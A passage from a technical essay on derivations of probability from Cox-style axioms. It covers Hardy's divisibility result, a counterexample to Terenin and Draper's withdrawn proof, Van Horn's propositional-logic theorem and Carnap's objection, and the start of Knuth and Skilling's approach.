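The function G makes a separate negation rule unnecessary. V and "not V" exclude each other and one of them is certain to hold, so G must return certainty for their plausibilities. Because G is strictly increasing, only one plausibility for "not V" gives this result. Anyone who rejects the negation rule will therefore reject G as well. Shafer, for example, would give "life around Sirius" and "no life around Sirius" a belief of 0 each, and "life or no life" a belief of 1. Two different impossible events also have a belief of 0 each, but so does their disjunction, so G(0, 0) would have to be both 1 and 0.

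### Why finite domains behave and infinite ones may not

Arnborg and Sjödin prove that every finite domain that meets their conditions has a plausibility function isomorphic to a probability. We can see how refinement yields the product rule by looking for a cost for each plausibility. Costs should add whenever F combines two plausibilities, and a less plausible event should cost more. (A logarithm with its sign reversed is such a cost.)

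A finite domain gives a finite list of equations and inequalities for the costs. By a standard theorem about linear inequalities, either the list has a solution or copies of its members add up to the contradiction 0 < 0. The table for the twelve-point example leads to such a contradiction, because its four equations together give 3/19 and (3 − δ)/19 the same cost, although the smaller plausibility should have the higher cost.

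If F is strictly increasing and refinement is available, we can turn any such absurdity into events by building a long conjunction of independent distinctions, one for each term in the sum. Evaluating this conjunction in two ways would make it strictly less plausible than itself, so no such absurdity can arise, and the costs exist. Finding a scale that also turns G into addition takes more work.

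On an infinite domain, infinitesimals can prevent real-valued probabilities from representing someone's beliefs. A person might think a dart could hit one particular point, but find this less plausible than any finite run of heads. If she considers only ten tosses, we can represent her beliefs by giving the dart a probability of 1/2000, which is below the 1/1024 for ten heads. Twenty tosses require a smaller probability, and a small enough one exists for any finite number of tosses. If she considers runs of every finite length at once, the only probability left for the dart is 0, which is already assigned to the impossible event.

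Arnborg and Sjödin found that an infinite domain needs a further condition, separability, which is necessary and sufficient. Roughly, if x is less plausible than y, then for some n, some number of copies of a reference event must lie between n copies of x and n copies of y in plausibility. Suppose the reference event is a coin landing heads, y is the dart hitting its point, and x is the dart hitting its point and a coin landing heads. However many copies of y we take, no run of heads is less plausible, so the condition fails.

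Without separability, they embed the plausibilities in an ordered field, a number system in which we can add, subtract, multiply, divide and rank any two elements, but which may contain infinitesimals. There is a smallest such field, and the embedding is unique. They conclude that every rational method must rest on sets of "extended" probability distributions, which may take infinitesimal values. Using sets accommodates people like the forecaster with two weather models, who has two distributions and declines to choose between them. They add that this conclusion needs some support from outside mathematics. One assumption that needs such support, used in the argument above, is that all refinements are permissible.

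### Hardy's scales

Hardy, in *Scaled Boolean Algebras* (2002), does without a conjunction function altogether. He assumes the following about degrees of belief:

- If x implies y, but y might be true without x, then x is less plausible than y.
- If x is less plausible than y, then "not x" is more plausible than "not y".
- If x is no more plausible than y given z, and also no more plausible given "not z", then x is no more plausible than y. If either comparison is strict, so is the conclusion.
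- Any two propositions are comparable.

The third assumption resembles Savage's "sure-thing principle" about preferences. Hardy calls it unfortunate that he needs the fourth, because many of his results also cover partial rankings like the forecaster's.

The first assumption excludes the three-valued assignment, in which "6" and "5 or 6" both have plausibility 1/2. It serves the same purpose as requiring F to be strictly increasing, but it is easier to judge because it concerns only pairs of events where one leaves more possibilities open than the other. Defenders of possibility theory will still reject it.

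From these assumptions Hardy shows that plausibility respects relative negation. If we consider only die-roll events that include 1 and no number above 4, the relative negation of "1 or 2" is "1, 3 or 4". Within any such limits, the more plausible an event is, the less plausible its relative negation is.

This is enough to recover the function G. Suppose x is no more plausible than y, and z excludes y. Let x₁ be the part of x outside z. Then x₁ and y both lie within "not z", and x₁ is no more plausible than y, so the negation of x₁ relative to "not z" is at least as plausible as that of y. Taking the ordinary negation of both shows that "x or z" is no more plausible than "y or z". Hardy uses this result three times to prove that the plausibility of a disjunction of exclusive events depends only on their separate plausibilities and increases strictly with each.

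A ranking can satisfy all of this and still match no probability. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted a conjecture of de Finetti's with a ranking of the events on five outcomes, a to e, that includes these comparisons:

- {a, d} is less plausible than {b, c}.
- {b, e} is less plausible than {c, d}.
- {c} is less plausible than {b, d}.
- {b, c, d} is less plausible than {a, e}.

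If probabilities matched this ranking, we could add the four inequalities. Both sides would contain the probabilities of a and e once and those of b, c and d twice, so a number would be smaller than itself.

Hardy calls a ranking divided if, whenever x is less plausible than y, some part of y is exactly as plausible as x. The ranking for a fair die is divided. For example, any three faces include two that are as plausible as any other two. The ranking for a coin biased 2 to 1 towards heads is not divided, because heads is a single outcome with no part as plausible as tails. Splitting heads into two equally plausible outcomes makes the ranking divided. Hardy calls a ranking divisible if we can make it divided by enlarging the domain.

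The ranking of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg is not divisible. If it were, the enlarged domain would contain a copy of c, meaning a second event as plausible as c and exclusive with b, c and d. We could then add the first two comparisons and remove b and d from both sides, which would make "a or e" less plausible than the two copies of c together. The fourth comparison makes "b, c or d" less plausible than "a or e", so it would also be less plausible than the two copies. Removing one copy of c from each side would make "b or d" less plausible than c, which contradicts the third comparison. Hardy proves that, in general, a ranking on a finite domain has a matching probability if and only if it is divisible.

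Division also shows what is wrong with the twelve-point example. Given {10, 11}, point 10 has plausibility 3/5 and point 11 has 2/5. We can split point 10 into three parts and point 11 into two, so that all five are equally plausible given {10, 11}. None of the parts is possible given point 12, so by Hardy's third assumption they are also equally plausible given {10, 11, 12}. If the plausibilities of exclusive parts still add, point 10 must have three fifths of the pair's 5/19, which is 3/19, but the example gives it (3 − δ)/19.

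For infinite domains, Hardy adds an Archimedean condition, which rules out infinitesimal plausibilities. He calls a plausibility infinitesimal if infinitely many mutually exclusive events are each at least that plausible. The plausibility of the dart hitting its point is infinitesimal, because the events "the first head comes on toss n" are mutually exclusive and each is more plausible. If a ranking is complete, divided and Archimedean, exactly one probability matches it.

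The product rule then follows without assuming that F exists. Hardy measures one plausibility against another by repeated subtraction. For example, if z is "a die shows at most 5" and x is "it shows 1 or 2", the plausibility of "x and z" goes into that of z twice, with a remainder of one face. That remainder goes into two faces exactly twice, so the ratio is 1/(2 + 1/2), or 2/5. When z is given, Hardy subtracts the plausibility of x from certainty instead. By the third assumption, comparisons between parts of z are the same whether or not z is given, so each step yields the same count. Hence P(x|z) = P(x and z)/P(z).

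Hardy defends the Archimedean condition by appeal to information content. A proposition less plausible than every finite run of heads would have infinitely more content than any of them, and he thinks it reasonable to insist that propositions have finite content. But "the dart hits the exact midpoint" takes only a few words, so content in Hardy's sense is not sentence length, and it is less clear why it should be finite.

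Dupré and Tipler accept that Hardy's theorem is true and call the development "important and nontrivial", but they doubt that anybody could verify its hypotheses in practice. They consider the conditions weaker than differentiability but just as problematic. This objection has less force on finite domains, where Hardy needs only divisibility, which a reader can test by trying to split outcomes, as with the five outcomes above.

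### Rolling the die again

Repetition seems a more natural way to enlarge a domain than splitting its outcomes, since anyone who has rolled a die can imagine rolling it again. Terenin and Draper built a proof on this idea in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*. Terenin withdrew the paper on 8 February 2020, citing "a critical error" that he and Draper could not repair without completely changing the framework. The withdrawal notice does not identify the error. The approach is still worth examining because others have taken it up and because the example of a die is enough to find a step that fails.

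The proof has five axioms:

1. Plausibilities are real numbers.
2. Sequential continuity: if the events V1, V2, V3 and so on each contain the one before and increase to V, their plausibilities increase to that of V.
3. The conjunction rule holds for some function F.
4. The negation rule holds for some function S.
5. Consistency under extension: if we repeat the experiment and let F(Bel(V|U), Bel(V'|U')) be the plausibility of "V on the first trial and V' on the second" given "U on the first and U' on the second", the first four axioms still hold.

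The fifth axiom allows any three plausibilities that occur separately to occur in succession along one chain of events. A single roll of a six-sided die has no chain of events with successive plausibilities 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, but three rolls do. Of the 216 outcomes of three rolls, 108 have an even first roll, 54 have even first and second rolls, and 27 have three even rolls, so each of these events has plausibility 1/2 given the one before. The same method works for any three plausibilities x, y and z that occur anywhere on the die. We put the event with plausibility z on the first roll, the one with y on the second and the one with x on the third, so the associativity equation must hold for x, y and z.

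Terenin and Draper also tried to derive density. If F is strictly increasing, a run of n sixes becomes less plausible as n grows, and they argue that its plausibility approaches that of an impossible event, so its negation approaches certainty. In ordinary probability, for example, "not three sixes in a row" has probability 215/216. The probability that this event occurs in every one of k independent trials falls from 1 toward 0 as k grows, in steps of less than 1/200, and longer runs of sixes make the steps as small as we like. Continuity fills the remaining gaps, so associativity holds on a whole interval and Aczél's theorem yields the product rule. The sum rule follows from Paris's lemmas and the second negation equation, which repetition also extends to all pairs of values.

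The result would improve on Paris's because it covers a single die and assumes less about F. Terenin and Draper stressed that they proved F to be strictly increasing, whereas Paris had assumed it. Their result therefore depends on that proof.

### Testing the axioms on one die

On a finite domain, the axiom of sequential continuity requires only that enlarging an event never makes it less plausible. With the six outcomes of a die, for example, an increasing sequence of events can grow at most six times and then stays the same, so its plausibilities automatically reach that of the final event.

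The three-valued assignment with the min rule meets this requirement, and a reader can check the other axioms one at a time.

| Axiom | Three-valued assignment on a die |
|---|---|
| Real numbers | The values are 0, 1/2 and 1 |
| Sequential continuity | An event that grows can go from 0 to 1/2 or from 1/2 to 1, but never down |
| Conjunction rule | F(x, y) is the smaller of x and y |
| Negation rule | S(x) = 1 − x |
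| Consistency under extension | Use the three-valued assignment on the 36 outcomes of two rolls |

The last row needs a short calculation, which considers "V on the first roll and V' on the second", given "U on the first and U' on the second".

- It is certain exactly when U implies V and U' implies V', and then the smaller of 1 and 1 is 1.
- It is excluded exactly when U excludes V or U' excludes V', and then one of the two values is 0, and so is the smaller.
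- Otherwise it is open, and neither value is 0 but at least one is 1/2, so the smaller is 1/2.

The three-valued assignment on two rolls therefore agrees with the min rule wherever the fifth axiom fixes a value, and it obeys the conjunction and negation rules on 36 outcomes as it does on six. The same holds for any larger number of rolls. The assignment satisfies all five axioms but is not isomorphic to a probability, so the theorem as stated is false.

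The error is in the second lemma, where Terenin and Draper try to prove that F is strictly increasing. They take a sequence of events that grows from the impossible event to the certain one, and infer this from the fact that the plausibility of the conjunction with a fixed event V must rise somewhere along the sequence. But a rise at one step does not guarantee a rise at every step where the input to F rises.

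On the die, let V be "at most 4", and let the growing events be the impossible event, "2", "at most 4" and any roll. Their plausibilities given V are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, and the plausibilities of their conjunctions with V are 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2. The conjunction becomes more plausible at the first step, as the lemma requires. At the second step, the plausibility given V rises from 1/2 to 1, but the plausibility of the conjunction stays at 1/2.

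The rest of the proof depends on this lemma. Under the min rule, a run of a thousand sixes is as plausible as a single six, so repetition produces no values other than 0, 1/2 and 1.

Ordinary probability would violate the axiom if "increase" were read strictly to save the lemma, so that an event had to gain plausibility whenever it gained an outcome. If a number between 0 and 1 is equally likely to lie anywhere, "less than 1/2" and "at most 1/2" have the same probability, although the second allows one more number. Terenin and Draper use this distribution to show that their axioms are consistent, so they cannot have meant the strict reading.

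Adding strict increase as a sixth axiom would exclude the three-valued assignment but leave another problem. Suppose an experiment has three outcomes with plausibilities ε, 1/2 and 1/2 − ε, where ε is infinitesimal. Cantor's theorem lets us represent these plausibilities by real numbers in the same order. Any finite number of repetitions has finitely many outcomes, so continuity again imposes no restriction, and F is strictly increasing. But for every n, n occurrences in a row of the outcome with plausibility 1/2 are more plausible than one occurrence of the outcome with plausibility ε. The plausibilities of these runs therefore do not approach that of an impossible event, although the proof requires them to. For any given number of repetitions, we can replace ε with a small enough real number, but no single change of scale works for every number of repetitions.

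Both examples depend on the number of trials being finite, and an axiom covering infinitely many trials would exclude them. For the three-valued assignment, consider the event that the first n rolls are sixes but some later roll is not. It is open for every n, so it and its negation both have plausibility 1/2. As n grows, these negations increase to the certain event, because no sequence of rolls can start with arbitrarily many sixes and also contain another number. Continuity would require their plausibilities to increase to 1, but they stay at 1/2.

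To rule out an infinitesimal plausibility ε, suppose that an outcome with plausibility 1/2 occurs on every one of an endless series of trials, and let h be the plausibility of this. An endless run is one such outcome followed by another endless run, so h = F(h, 1/2). But h is also F(h, 1), so if F is strictly increasing, h must be the value of an impossible event. By the negation rule, the run is then certain to break eventually. By continuity, the plausibility that it breaks within n trials must increase to 1 as n grows. This contradicts the existence of ε, because 1 − ε is less than 1 but greater than all of these plausibilities.

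These two calculations show that strict increase must be assumed if the experiment is repeated only finitely often, and that continuity can serve the purpose Terenin and Draper intended only when infinitely many trials are considered. They do not give a new proof of the theorem.

### Adding up infinitely many events

Sequential continuity also gives countable additivity, and this does not depend on the faulty lemma. Cox's rules give the probability of a disjunction of finitely many mutually exclusive events, and countable additivity extends this to an infinite sequence of them. For example, the first head in a series of fair coin tosses may come on toss 1, 2, 3 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These sum to 1, the probability that a head eventually comes up.

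The finite rules do not guarantee countable additivity. Suppose somebody has chosen a positive whole number and we regard every choice as equally plausible. Each number must have probability 0, because if they all had the same positive probability, enough of them would add up to more than 1. The finite rules allow this even if we are certain that the person chose a number. Countable additivity rules it out, since the zeros add up to 0.

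Continuity excludes this lottery because "at most n" has probability 0 for every n, yet these events increase to the certain event, which has probability 1. In general, let Wₙ be the event that one of the first n exclusive events on a list occurs. By the sum rule, its probability is the sum of the first n probabilities. As n grows, Wₙ increases to the event that something on the list occurs, so by continuity the sums increase to that event's probability. This step also works after other derivations of the finite rules, provided the change of scale is continuous. Hardy has a similar theorem, in which a suitable kind of continuity makes a ranking additive over infinite collections of events.

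The first version of Terenin's paper, *Rigorizing and Extending the Cox-Jaynes Derivation of Probability* (2015), already presents countable additivity as a way to justify Bayesian statistics for continuous quantities, including methods in which the unknown is an entire probability distribution. The later version acknowledges that followers of de Finetti have long disputed whether to assume continuity. De Finetti did not want to forbid the lottery on whole numbers. The argument above turns the dispute about infinite sums into one about continuity. People may find continuity easier to judge, but the finite rules don't settle whether to assume it.

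### Repetition beyond classical logic

In *The universal logic of repeated experiments*, dated April 2026, Sergio Grillo of the Instituto Balseiro in Argentina asks what the events of a repeated experiment are when the events of a single trial do not obey classical logic, as in quantum mechanics.

An event of two die rolls is a set of pairs, and we can build any such set by joining events like "even on the first roll and at most 4 on the second" with "or". Quantum events are not sets of outcomes, so Grillo constructs "or" formally. He starts with lists of events, where each event specifies one proposition per trial. He treats two lists as the same if every entry in either one implies some entry in the other. He then defines a negation and keeps only the lists that equal their own double negation.

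The resulting event space covers infinitely many repetitions, and every other acceptable event space for the repeated experiment is a simplification of it. The resulting space obeys classical logic exactly when the events of the single trial do, so repeating a quantum experiment never makes its logic classical.

Grillo plans to use this construction in future work for a version of Cox's theorem on general event spaces. He takes the idea from Terenin and Draper's preprint and reasons that, because endless repetition always yields infinitely many events, density "has a greater chance of being satisfied". But infinitely many events are not enough for density, since the three-valued assignment gives them only three plausibilities. Endless repetition helps once continuity or a similar axiom connects the infinite events to the finite ones, but Grillo's construction does not yet include plausibilities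 that such an axiom could apply to.

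## Deriving probability from invariances of propositional logic

A reasoner can enlarge her domain by giving an old proposition a new name or defining a symbol as shorthand for a combination of propositions, without splitting an outcome or rolling a die again. Neither step should change how plausible she finds anything else. Two papers published in 2017 derive probability from requirements of this kind. Neither paper has to assume density, and the later one also doesn't assume that plausibilities are real numbers or that a conjunction function exists.

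### Renaming and urns

Jaynes wanted reasoners in equivalent states of knowledge to assign equal plausibilities. Clayton and Waddington made this idea exact by requiring that plausibility stay the same when we replace every propositional symbol in a question, and in the information behind it, with another symbol, never using one new symbol for two old ones. For example, a must be as plausible given "a or b" as c is given "c or d".

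Clayton and Waddington apply this principle to what they call an N-urn, where the reasoner knows only that exactly one of N propositions is true, as when somebody draws one ball from an urn of N numbered balls. In a 6-urn, swapping the names of balls 1 and 2 doesn't change her information, so the two balls are equally plausible. The same goes for any two sets with the same number of balls. For N-urns, their proof yields the classical definition of probability, the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible cases, as a theorem.

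Urns of every size guarantee density for the same reason that dice with every number of faces do. Clayton and Waddington can therefore prove the density condition that Paris had to assume.

A 6-urn also shows how the strict increase of the conjunction function F can be proved. Given that the ball is 1, 2 or 3, "1 or 2" is more plausible than "1". When F combines each of these plausibilities with 1/2, the plausibility of "1, 2 or 3", it must return 1/3 for "1 or 2" and 1/6 for "1", so the larger first input gives the larger output. The argument assumes that adding a ball to a set always makes the set more plausible. A defender of the min rule would deny this assumption, but it is easier to judge than a claim about F.

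Van Horn said that Clayton and Waddington had most of their proof by this stage and never needed to solve an equation for F or S. He considered it an entirely new proof of Cox's result, but he counted eleven assumptions in it and set out to use fewer.

### Four requirements

Van Horn's *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* treats plausibility as an extension of logical consequence. In propositional logic, a premise X may prove a formula A, refute it or leave it open. The plausibility function Bel(A|X) is meant to represent the degrees between proof and refutation. Van Horn assumes only that some of its values rank above others, so they need not be numbers.

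The same function Bel applies to all subjects. He compares it to a computer program that receives the two formulas as text and has no other source of information, so X has to contain everything the reasoner knows about the subject, including what the symbols mean. For a die, X is the formula for "exactly one of s1 to s6 is true".

Van Horn requires the following:

- Equivalence: if X and Y are logically equivalent, and A and B are equivalent given X, then Bel(A|X) = Bel(B|Y).
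- Definition: if the symbol s does not occur in A, X or E, adding the definition "s if and only if E" to the premise leaves Bel(A|X) unchanged.
- Irrelevance: adding a formula that shares no symbol with A or X, and is not a contradiction, leaves Bel(A|X) unchanged.
- Strict order: if, given X, B follows from A but A does not follow from B, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

Each requirement carries over a property of deductive logic. For example, a mathematician who introduces an abbreviation cannot prove anything new in the old vocabulary, and a premise about the weather proves nothing about prime numbers. Van Horn thinks such requirements leave far less room for objections than Cox's did. Van Horn's requirements include no rule for "not" or "and".

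### Reducing a question to an urn

The proof relies mainly on a procedure that turns any question, such as how plausible s1 is given "s1 or s2", into one about an N-urn.

1. Three truth assignments make the premise true: both symbols are true, only s1 is true, or only s2 is true.
2. We define a new symbol for each assignment. Let t1 mean "s1 and s2", t2 mean "s1 and not s2", and t3 mean "s2 and not s1". By the definition requirement, the plausibility of s1 does not change.
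3. Given the premise, s1 is equivalent to "t1 or t2", so we may ask about "t1 or t2" instead.
4. We now rewrite the premise. "s1 or s2", together with the three definitions, is logically equivalent to "exactly one of t1, t2 and t3 is true" together with "s1 if and only if t1 or t2" and "s2 if and only if t1 or t3".
5. In this form s1 and s2 occur only in their own definitions, so the definition requirement lets us delete both.

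This leaves the plausibility of drawing ball 1 or 2 from a 3-urn. The same steps work for any formulas A and X. If n truth assignments satisfy X, and m of these also satisfy A, then Bel(A|X) equals the plausibility of drawing one of the first m balls from an n-urn, so it depends only on m and n.

Next we need to show that "2 of 3" has the same plausibility as "4 of 6". We add the irrelevant premise that exactly one of two new symbols, u1 and u2, is true. Each of the three possibilities splits in two, so there are now six, four of them favourable, and the irrelevance requirement keeps the plausibility the same. Using k new symbols instead of two multiplies both counts by k, so the plausibility depends only on their ratio.

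Because the order is strict, different ratios get different plausibilities. For example, 3/5 and 2/3 equal 9/15 and 10/15. In an urn of 15 balls, "one of the first nine balls" implies "one of the first ten" but not the other way round, so 3/5 gets a strictly lower plausibility than 2/3. Any two fractions have a common denominator, so any two plausibilities are comparable. Cox assumed this comparability by using real numbers, whereas Van Horn proves it.

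The final result is that on some scale P, which preserves the order of the plausibilities,

P(A|X) = (number of truth assignments that satisfy A and X) / (number that satisfy X).

In the example, s1 has plausibility 2/3 given "s1 or s2". The rules of probability follow by counting. If X is true in n assignments, B is also true in p of these, and A is true in m of those p, then the product rule is the identity m/n = (p/n) × (m/p). Van Horn also checked that this way of counting meets all four requirements, so the requirements are consistent.

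Van Horn points out that the three-valued assignment meets the first three requirements and fails only the strict order. If each of n symbols s1, s2, ..., sn implies the next, and no implication runs the other way, the strict order requires at least n different values. Since n can be any number, no finite set of values is enough. The old dispute over strict increase therefore now applies to this requirement, which closely resembles Hardy's first assumption.

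### Where unequal probabilities come from

The theorem gives the same probability to every truth assignment that the premise allows, but it can still give unequal probabilities to the propositions we care about. For example, let the premise be the definition "s if and only if t1 or t2". The premise allows four truth assignments, one for each way of assigning truth values to t1 and t2. Since s is true in three of them, its probability is 3/4, whereas without the definition it would be 1/2.

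Van Horn's example is a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. There are three boxes with two drawers each. One box holds a gold coin in both drawers, one holds a silver coin in both, and one holds a gold coin in one drawer and a silver coin in the other. You open the first drawer of the second box and find gold. The other drawer holds gold with probability 2/3, not 1/2, even though the second box can only be the all-gold box or the mixed one.

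Counting with all three boxes gives a different answer, 2/3, which agrees with Bayes's rule. If the second box is the mixed one, the all-gold and all-silver boxes can stand in two orders, which makes two cases. If the second box is the all-gold one, the other boxes can also stand in two orders, and the mixed box can have its gold coin in either drawer, which makes four cases. The other drawer of the second box therefore holds gold in four of the six cases. The facts about the unopened boxes, which seemed irrelevant, affect the answer because the premise links them to the second box.

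### How a definition forces equal chances

The rules of probability alone do not require truth assignments to be equally probable. *On probability and logic* (Sernadas, 2016) shows that assigning probabilities to formulas is equivalent to assigning them to truth assignments. Two propositional symbols have four truth assignments, and any four non-negative numbers that sum to 1 obey Cox's rules, but Van Horn's requirements allow only 1/4 for each.

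The definition requirement excludes the others. Someone who gives every symbol probability 0.6, independently of the rest, meets the requirements of equivalence, irrelevance and strict order. Suppose she now adds the definition "s if and only if not t" to her premise. Two assignments remain, "t and not s" and "s and not t". Each had probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so adding an abbreviation lowers her probability for t from 0.6 to 1/2.

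She can object that she would never treat an abbreviation as evidence. She had no opinion about s before she coined it, so when she defines it as "not t", she gives it probability 0.4 and t keeps its 0.6. Statisticians normally introduce new quantities this way, and it is harmless in the sense Van Horn wanted.

His Bel cannot work like this, because it already covers an unlimited stock of symbols and treats a definition as another premise. In his approach, the 0.6 has to come from information about t in the premise. The requirement therefore contains a version of the old principle that cases we cannot tell apart are equally probable, though it looks as modest as the others. Someone who accepts Cox's rules as constraints on personal opinion and wants to choose her own starting probabilities has good reason to reject it.

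### A hundred successes

Rudolf Carnap had considered equal chances for all truth assignments in his *Logical Foundations of Probability* and rejected them because adopting this rule meant "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". Let xn mean that the nth trial succeeds, and suppose the premise contains only that the first hundred trials succeeded. Two truth assignments to x101 remain, one of which makes it true, so the next success has probability 1/2. It would also have been 1/2 after a hundred failures.

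Carnap proposed a different function, c*. For a single property, it works as if the trials had an unknown success rate that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After a hundred successes, it gives another success a probability of 101/102, or about 0.990. He did not claim that c* was the only adequate choice, and he later replaced it with a family of functions, one for each value of a number λ.

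Van Horn objects that c* breaks the irrelevance requirement. With no background information, x1 to x100 share no symbol with x101, so they should not affect its probability. If earlier trials are evidence about later ones, that connection is knowledge that Carnap left out of the premise.

Van Horn then shows how to put it in. A small version of his construction has three possible success rates, 0, 1/2 and 1, and the premise allows exactly one of them. On each trial there are also two hidden states, and exactly one of them holds. If the rate is 0, both states lead to failure. If it is 1/2, the first state leads to success and the second to failure. If it is 1, both lead to success. For two trials, the premise allows twelve truth assignments:

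| Success rate | Assignments | First trial succeeds | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 5 |

The first success has probability 6/12. Given that success, the second has probability 5/6, so the reasoner learns from the first. With 101 evenly spaced rates from 0 to 1 and a hundred hidden states per trial, a hundred successes raise the probability of another success to about 0.994. Finer divisions bring this probability as close as we like to Carnap's 0.990.

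This answers Carnap's charge that equal chances make learning impossible, but it leaves open which premise a reasoner should adopt. If she allows only the rates 0 and 1, a single success makes her certain that every other trial is a success, and if she allows only 1/2, she never learns. Van Horn agrees with Jaynes that different inductive rules correspond to different prior information, so there is no general rule. Bayesians who used to choose among prior probabilities now have to choose among premises.

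### Can all evidence go into a premise?

A premise is supposed to be something the reasoner knows, and a premise about hidden states can be known when those states are real. For example, if a doctor knows that three of the hundred patients on a list have a disease, and that her next patient is on the list, she can truthfully write down a hundred possibilities and count three of them as cases of the disease.

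With a bent coin, or an atom that has probability 3/5 of decaying within the hour, a reasoner has to invent the states. Van Horn's construction likewise begins with imagined fine-grained states. For the atom, she would write that exactly one of five conditions holds and that three of them lead to decay, though standard quantum mechanics contains no such conditions. This gives the right probability, but the premise does not describe what she knows.

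Van Horn acknowledges this limit, asking whether background information might include "soft" relationships, mere tendencies of propositions to go together, that no formula expresses. He leaves the question open and proves only what follows if the information is in propositional form. That condition is the most disputable part of the theorem for anyone whose evidence comes from a hesitant witness or involves a physical chance.

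A second difficulty arises even when every statement in the premise is true. In the Sirius example, giving each listed possibility equal probability raised the probability of life from 1/3 to 2/5 once the list distinguished one planet from several. The theorem also gives 2/5 if the reasoner adds a symbol for "several planets" and the premise that several planets implies planets. Five truth assignments then remain, two of them with life, although the new premise is a truism with no bearing on life.

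She could instead introduce a free symbol r and define "several planets" as "planets and r". This also guarantees that "several planets" implies "planets", but the probability of life stays at 1/3. Both descriptions are reasonable, and the four requirements do not determine which one she should use.

Van Horn proves that changing vocabulary leaves plausibilities unchanged if the possibilities under the two vocabularies match one to one. For example, it makes no difference whether we describe a quantity with symbols for "equal to 3" or with symbols for "at most 3". The proof doesn't cover a change from five possibilities to six, so Shafer's objection to dividing ignorance into equal shares still applies there. Van Horn's earlier reply to Shafer, that different lists express different information, is harder to defend in this case, because it is hard to say what someone learns by merely coining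 a word for "several planets".

### Rational values and infinite domains

Counting truth assignments gives only rational probabilities. An atom with a half-life of one hour decays within half an hour with probability 1 − 1/√2, which is irrational, so no premise gives exactly that value. A premise with 29 favourable cases out of 99 comes close, and in practice the difference does not matter.

For continuous quantities, Van Horn follows Jaynes's policy of solving a finite version first and then letting the number of propositions grow. Suppose a point (x, y) lies in the unit square and we know that y is less than x². To find the probability that y is also less than (1 − x)², one divides the square into small cells, with a symbol for each strip, and counts the cells that satisfy the premise. As the cells shrink, the fraction of these that also satisfy the second inequality tends to 1/4. Van Horn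 proves that suitable sequences of formulas exist for a large class of such questions, provided the premise has a positive probability.

He calls this an incomplete solution. It does not yet cover quantities with no upper or lower limit, or an endless series of trials with an unknown success rate, though he believes both can be handled. The limits also depend on the choice of vocabulary. Suppose we know only that a square has a side of at most one metre. The probability that the side is below half a metre is 1/2 if the symbols stand for the binary digits of the side, but 1/4 if they stand for the binary digits of the area, since the same event is then an area below a quarter of a square metre.

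Under a blank premise the trials are independent, so a law that covers infinitely many of them has probability 0, as with Chapman's vertebrates. Under the premise with three success rates, however, a third of the possibilities have a rate of 1, so a law without exceptions starts with probability 1/3. Here too the premise, not the theorem, determines whether a reasoner can come to believe a law.

When Van Horn announced the theorem on the web forum LessWrong, in the post *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, a reader noticed that it also requires every possibility the premise leaves open to have a probability above zero. This follows because the order is strict, meaning "less than" and not "at most". The reader called this a pretty strong assumption, and Van Horn asked in reply how anybody could be completely confident that a possibility is false without information that rules it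 out.

The reply is convincing for finite domains but less so for a dart that lands somewhere on a line. No information rules out the exact midpoint, but in the limit its probability is 0, so adding the midpoint to an event leaves the event's probability unchanged. The strict order therefore holds for Van Horn's formulas but fails for the infinite domains he wants to handle with them.

Readers also argued about whether anyone could do the counting. One gave the example of ten ravens and ten crows, each black or white, and said it needs only probabilities for a finite and rather small set of possible worlds. That set has 2²⁰ members, a little over a million, and each additional bird doubles it. Others answered that no one can write down such a list for a real problem, and that practitioners instead choose a model with a few parameters. This is an objection to using the theorem as a method,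 whereas Van Horn's claim is about which answers are right, however one reaches them.

### Old objections to the new theorem

Halpern's twelve-point example cannot arise under these requirements, because ratios of counts do not allow his δ. Hardy's division into equally plausible parts also ruled out δ.

Van Horn says that the controversy over Halpern's example was unnecessary, because Halpern assumed a different plausibility function for each domain. This is a little unfair, since Halpern asked what follows from Cox's two rules, and Cox did not list a single function for all domains among his assumptions. Van Horn has a better reply to someone who insists on a fixed, finite list of events. His proof needs only new definitions and unrelated premises. Anyone who uses propositional logic can already add both, so he calls a ban on them artificial. Paris's density condition is much stronger,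 because it requires events with particular plausibilities.

Van Horn allows values of any kind, so Shafer could no longer be faulted for using two numbers. Defenders of belief functions must instead reject the strict order. Suppose Shafer knows only that one of three balls has been drawn, and leaves all his belief uncommitted. "Ball 1" and "ball 1 or 2" then both have belief 0 and upper value 1, so the pairs are equal and the strict order fails. Shafer can answer that his numbers measure support, and that he has no evidence for either proposition. The strict order is hard to deny for someone choosing between bets, since a ticket on two balls wins whenever a ticket on one of them does, but it is much easier to deny for support.

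The theorem also restricts the forecaster who would not rank rain against snow. If her premise states that one of her two weather models is right, and each model has ten hidden states divided among the outcomes in proportion to its forecast, then counting the twenty truth assignments gives the same probabilities as trusting the models equally. Equal trust was one of her many options, but the theorem now requires it. To avoid this, she must either describe the models differently or deny that a formula can express her doubts about them.

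The theorem does not resolve Chapman's objection about "all" and "some". He remarked on Twitter that it looked like an interesting alternative approach to Cox's result but had no bearing on the difference between propositional and predicate logic.

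## Derivations that start from adding or averaging

Cox derived the product rule first and then the sum rule. Three other derivations start from the rule for "or", or from the average value of an uncertain quantity, and reach the product rule last. None of them assumes that F is continuous or differentiable, so each needs another assumption to justify the arithmetic.

### Building a scale from copies

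Cox applied associativity to "and", whereas Knuth and Skilling (2010), in *Foundations of Inference*, apply it first to "or". Kevin Knuth is a physicist in Albany, New York, and John Skilling is a consultant on data analysis. They start from finitely many outcomes and give a real number to every event. If V and V' exclude each other, a function G gives the value of "V or V'" from their separate values, and these axioms govern it:

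- Every possible event has a value above 0, the value of the impossible event.
- If x < y, then G(x, z) < G(y, z) and G(z, x) < G(z, y).
- G(G(x, y), z) = G(x, G(y, z)).

One more axiom, associativity along a chain of nested events, later gives the product rule. Two others, about unrelated systems such as card suits and musical keys, are not needed to derive the rules of probability.

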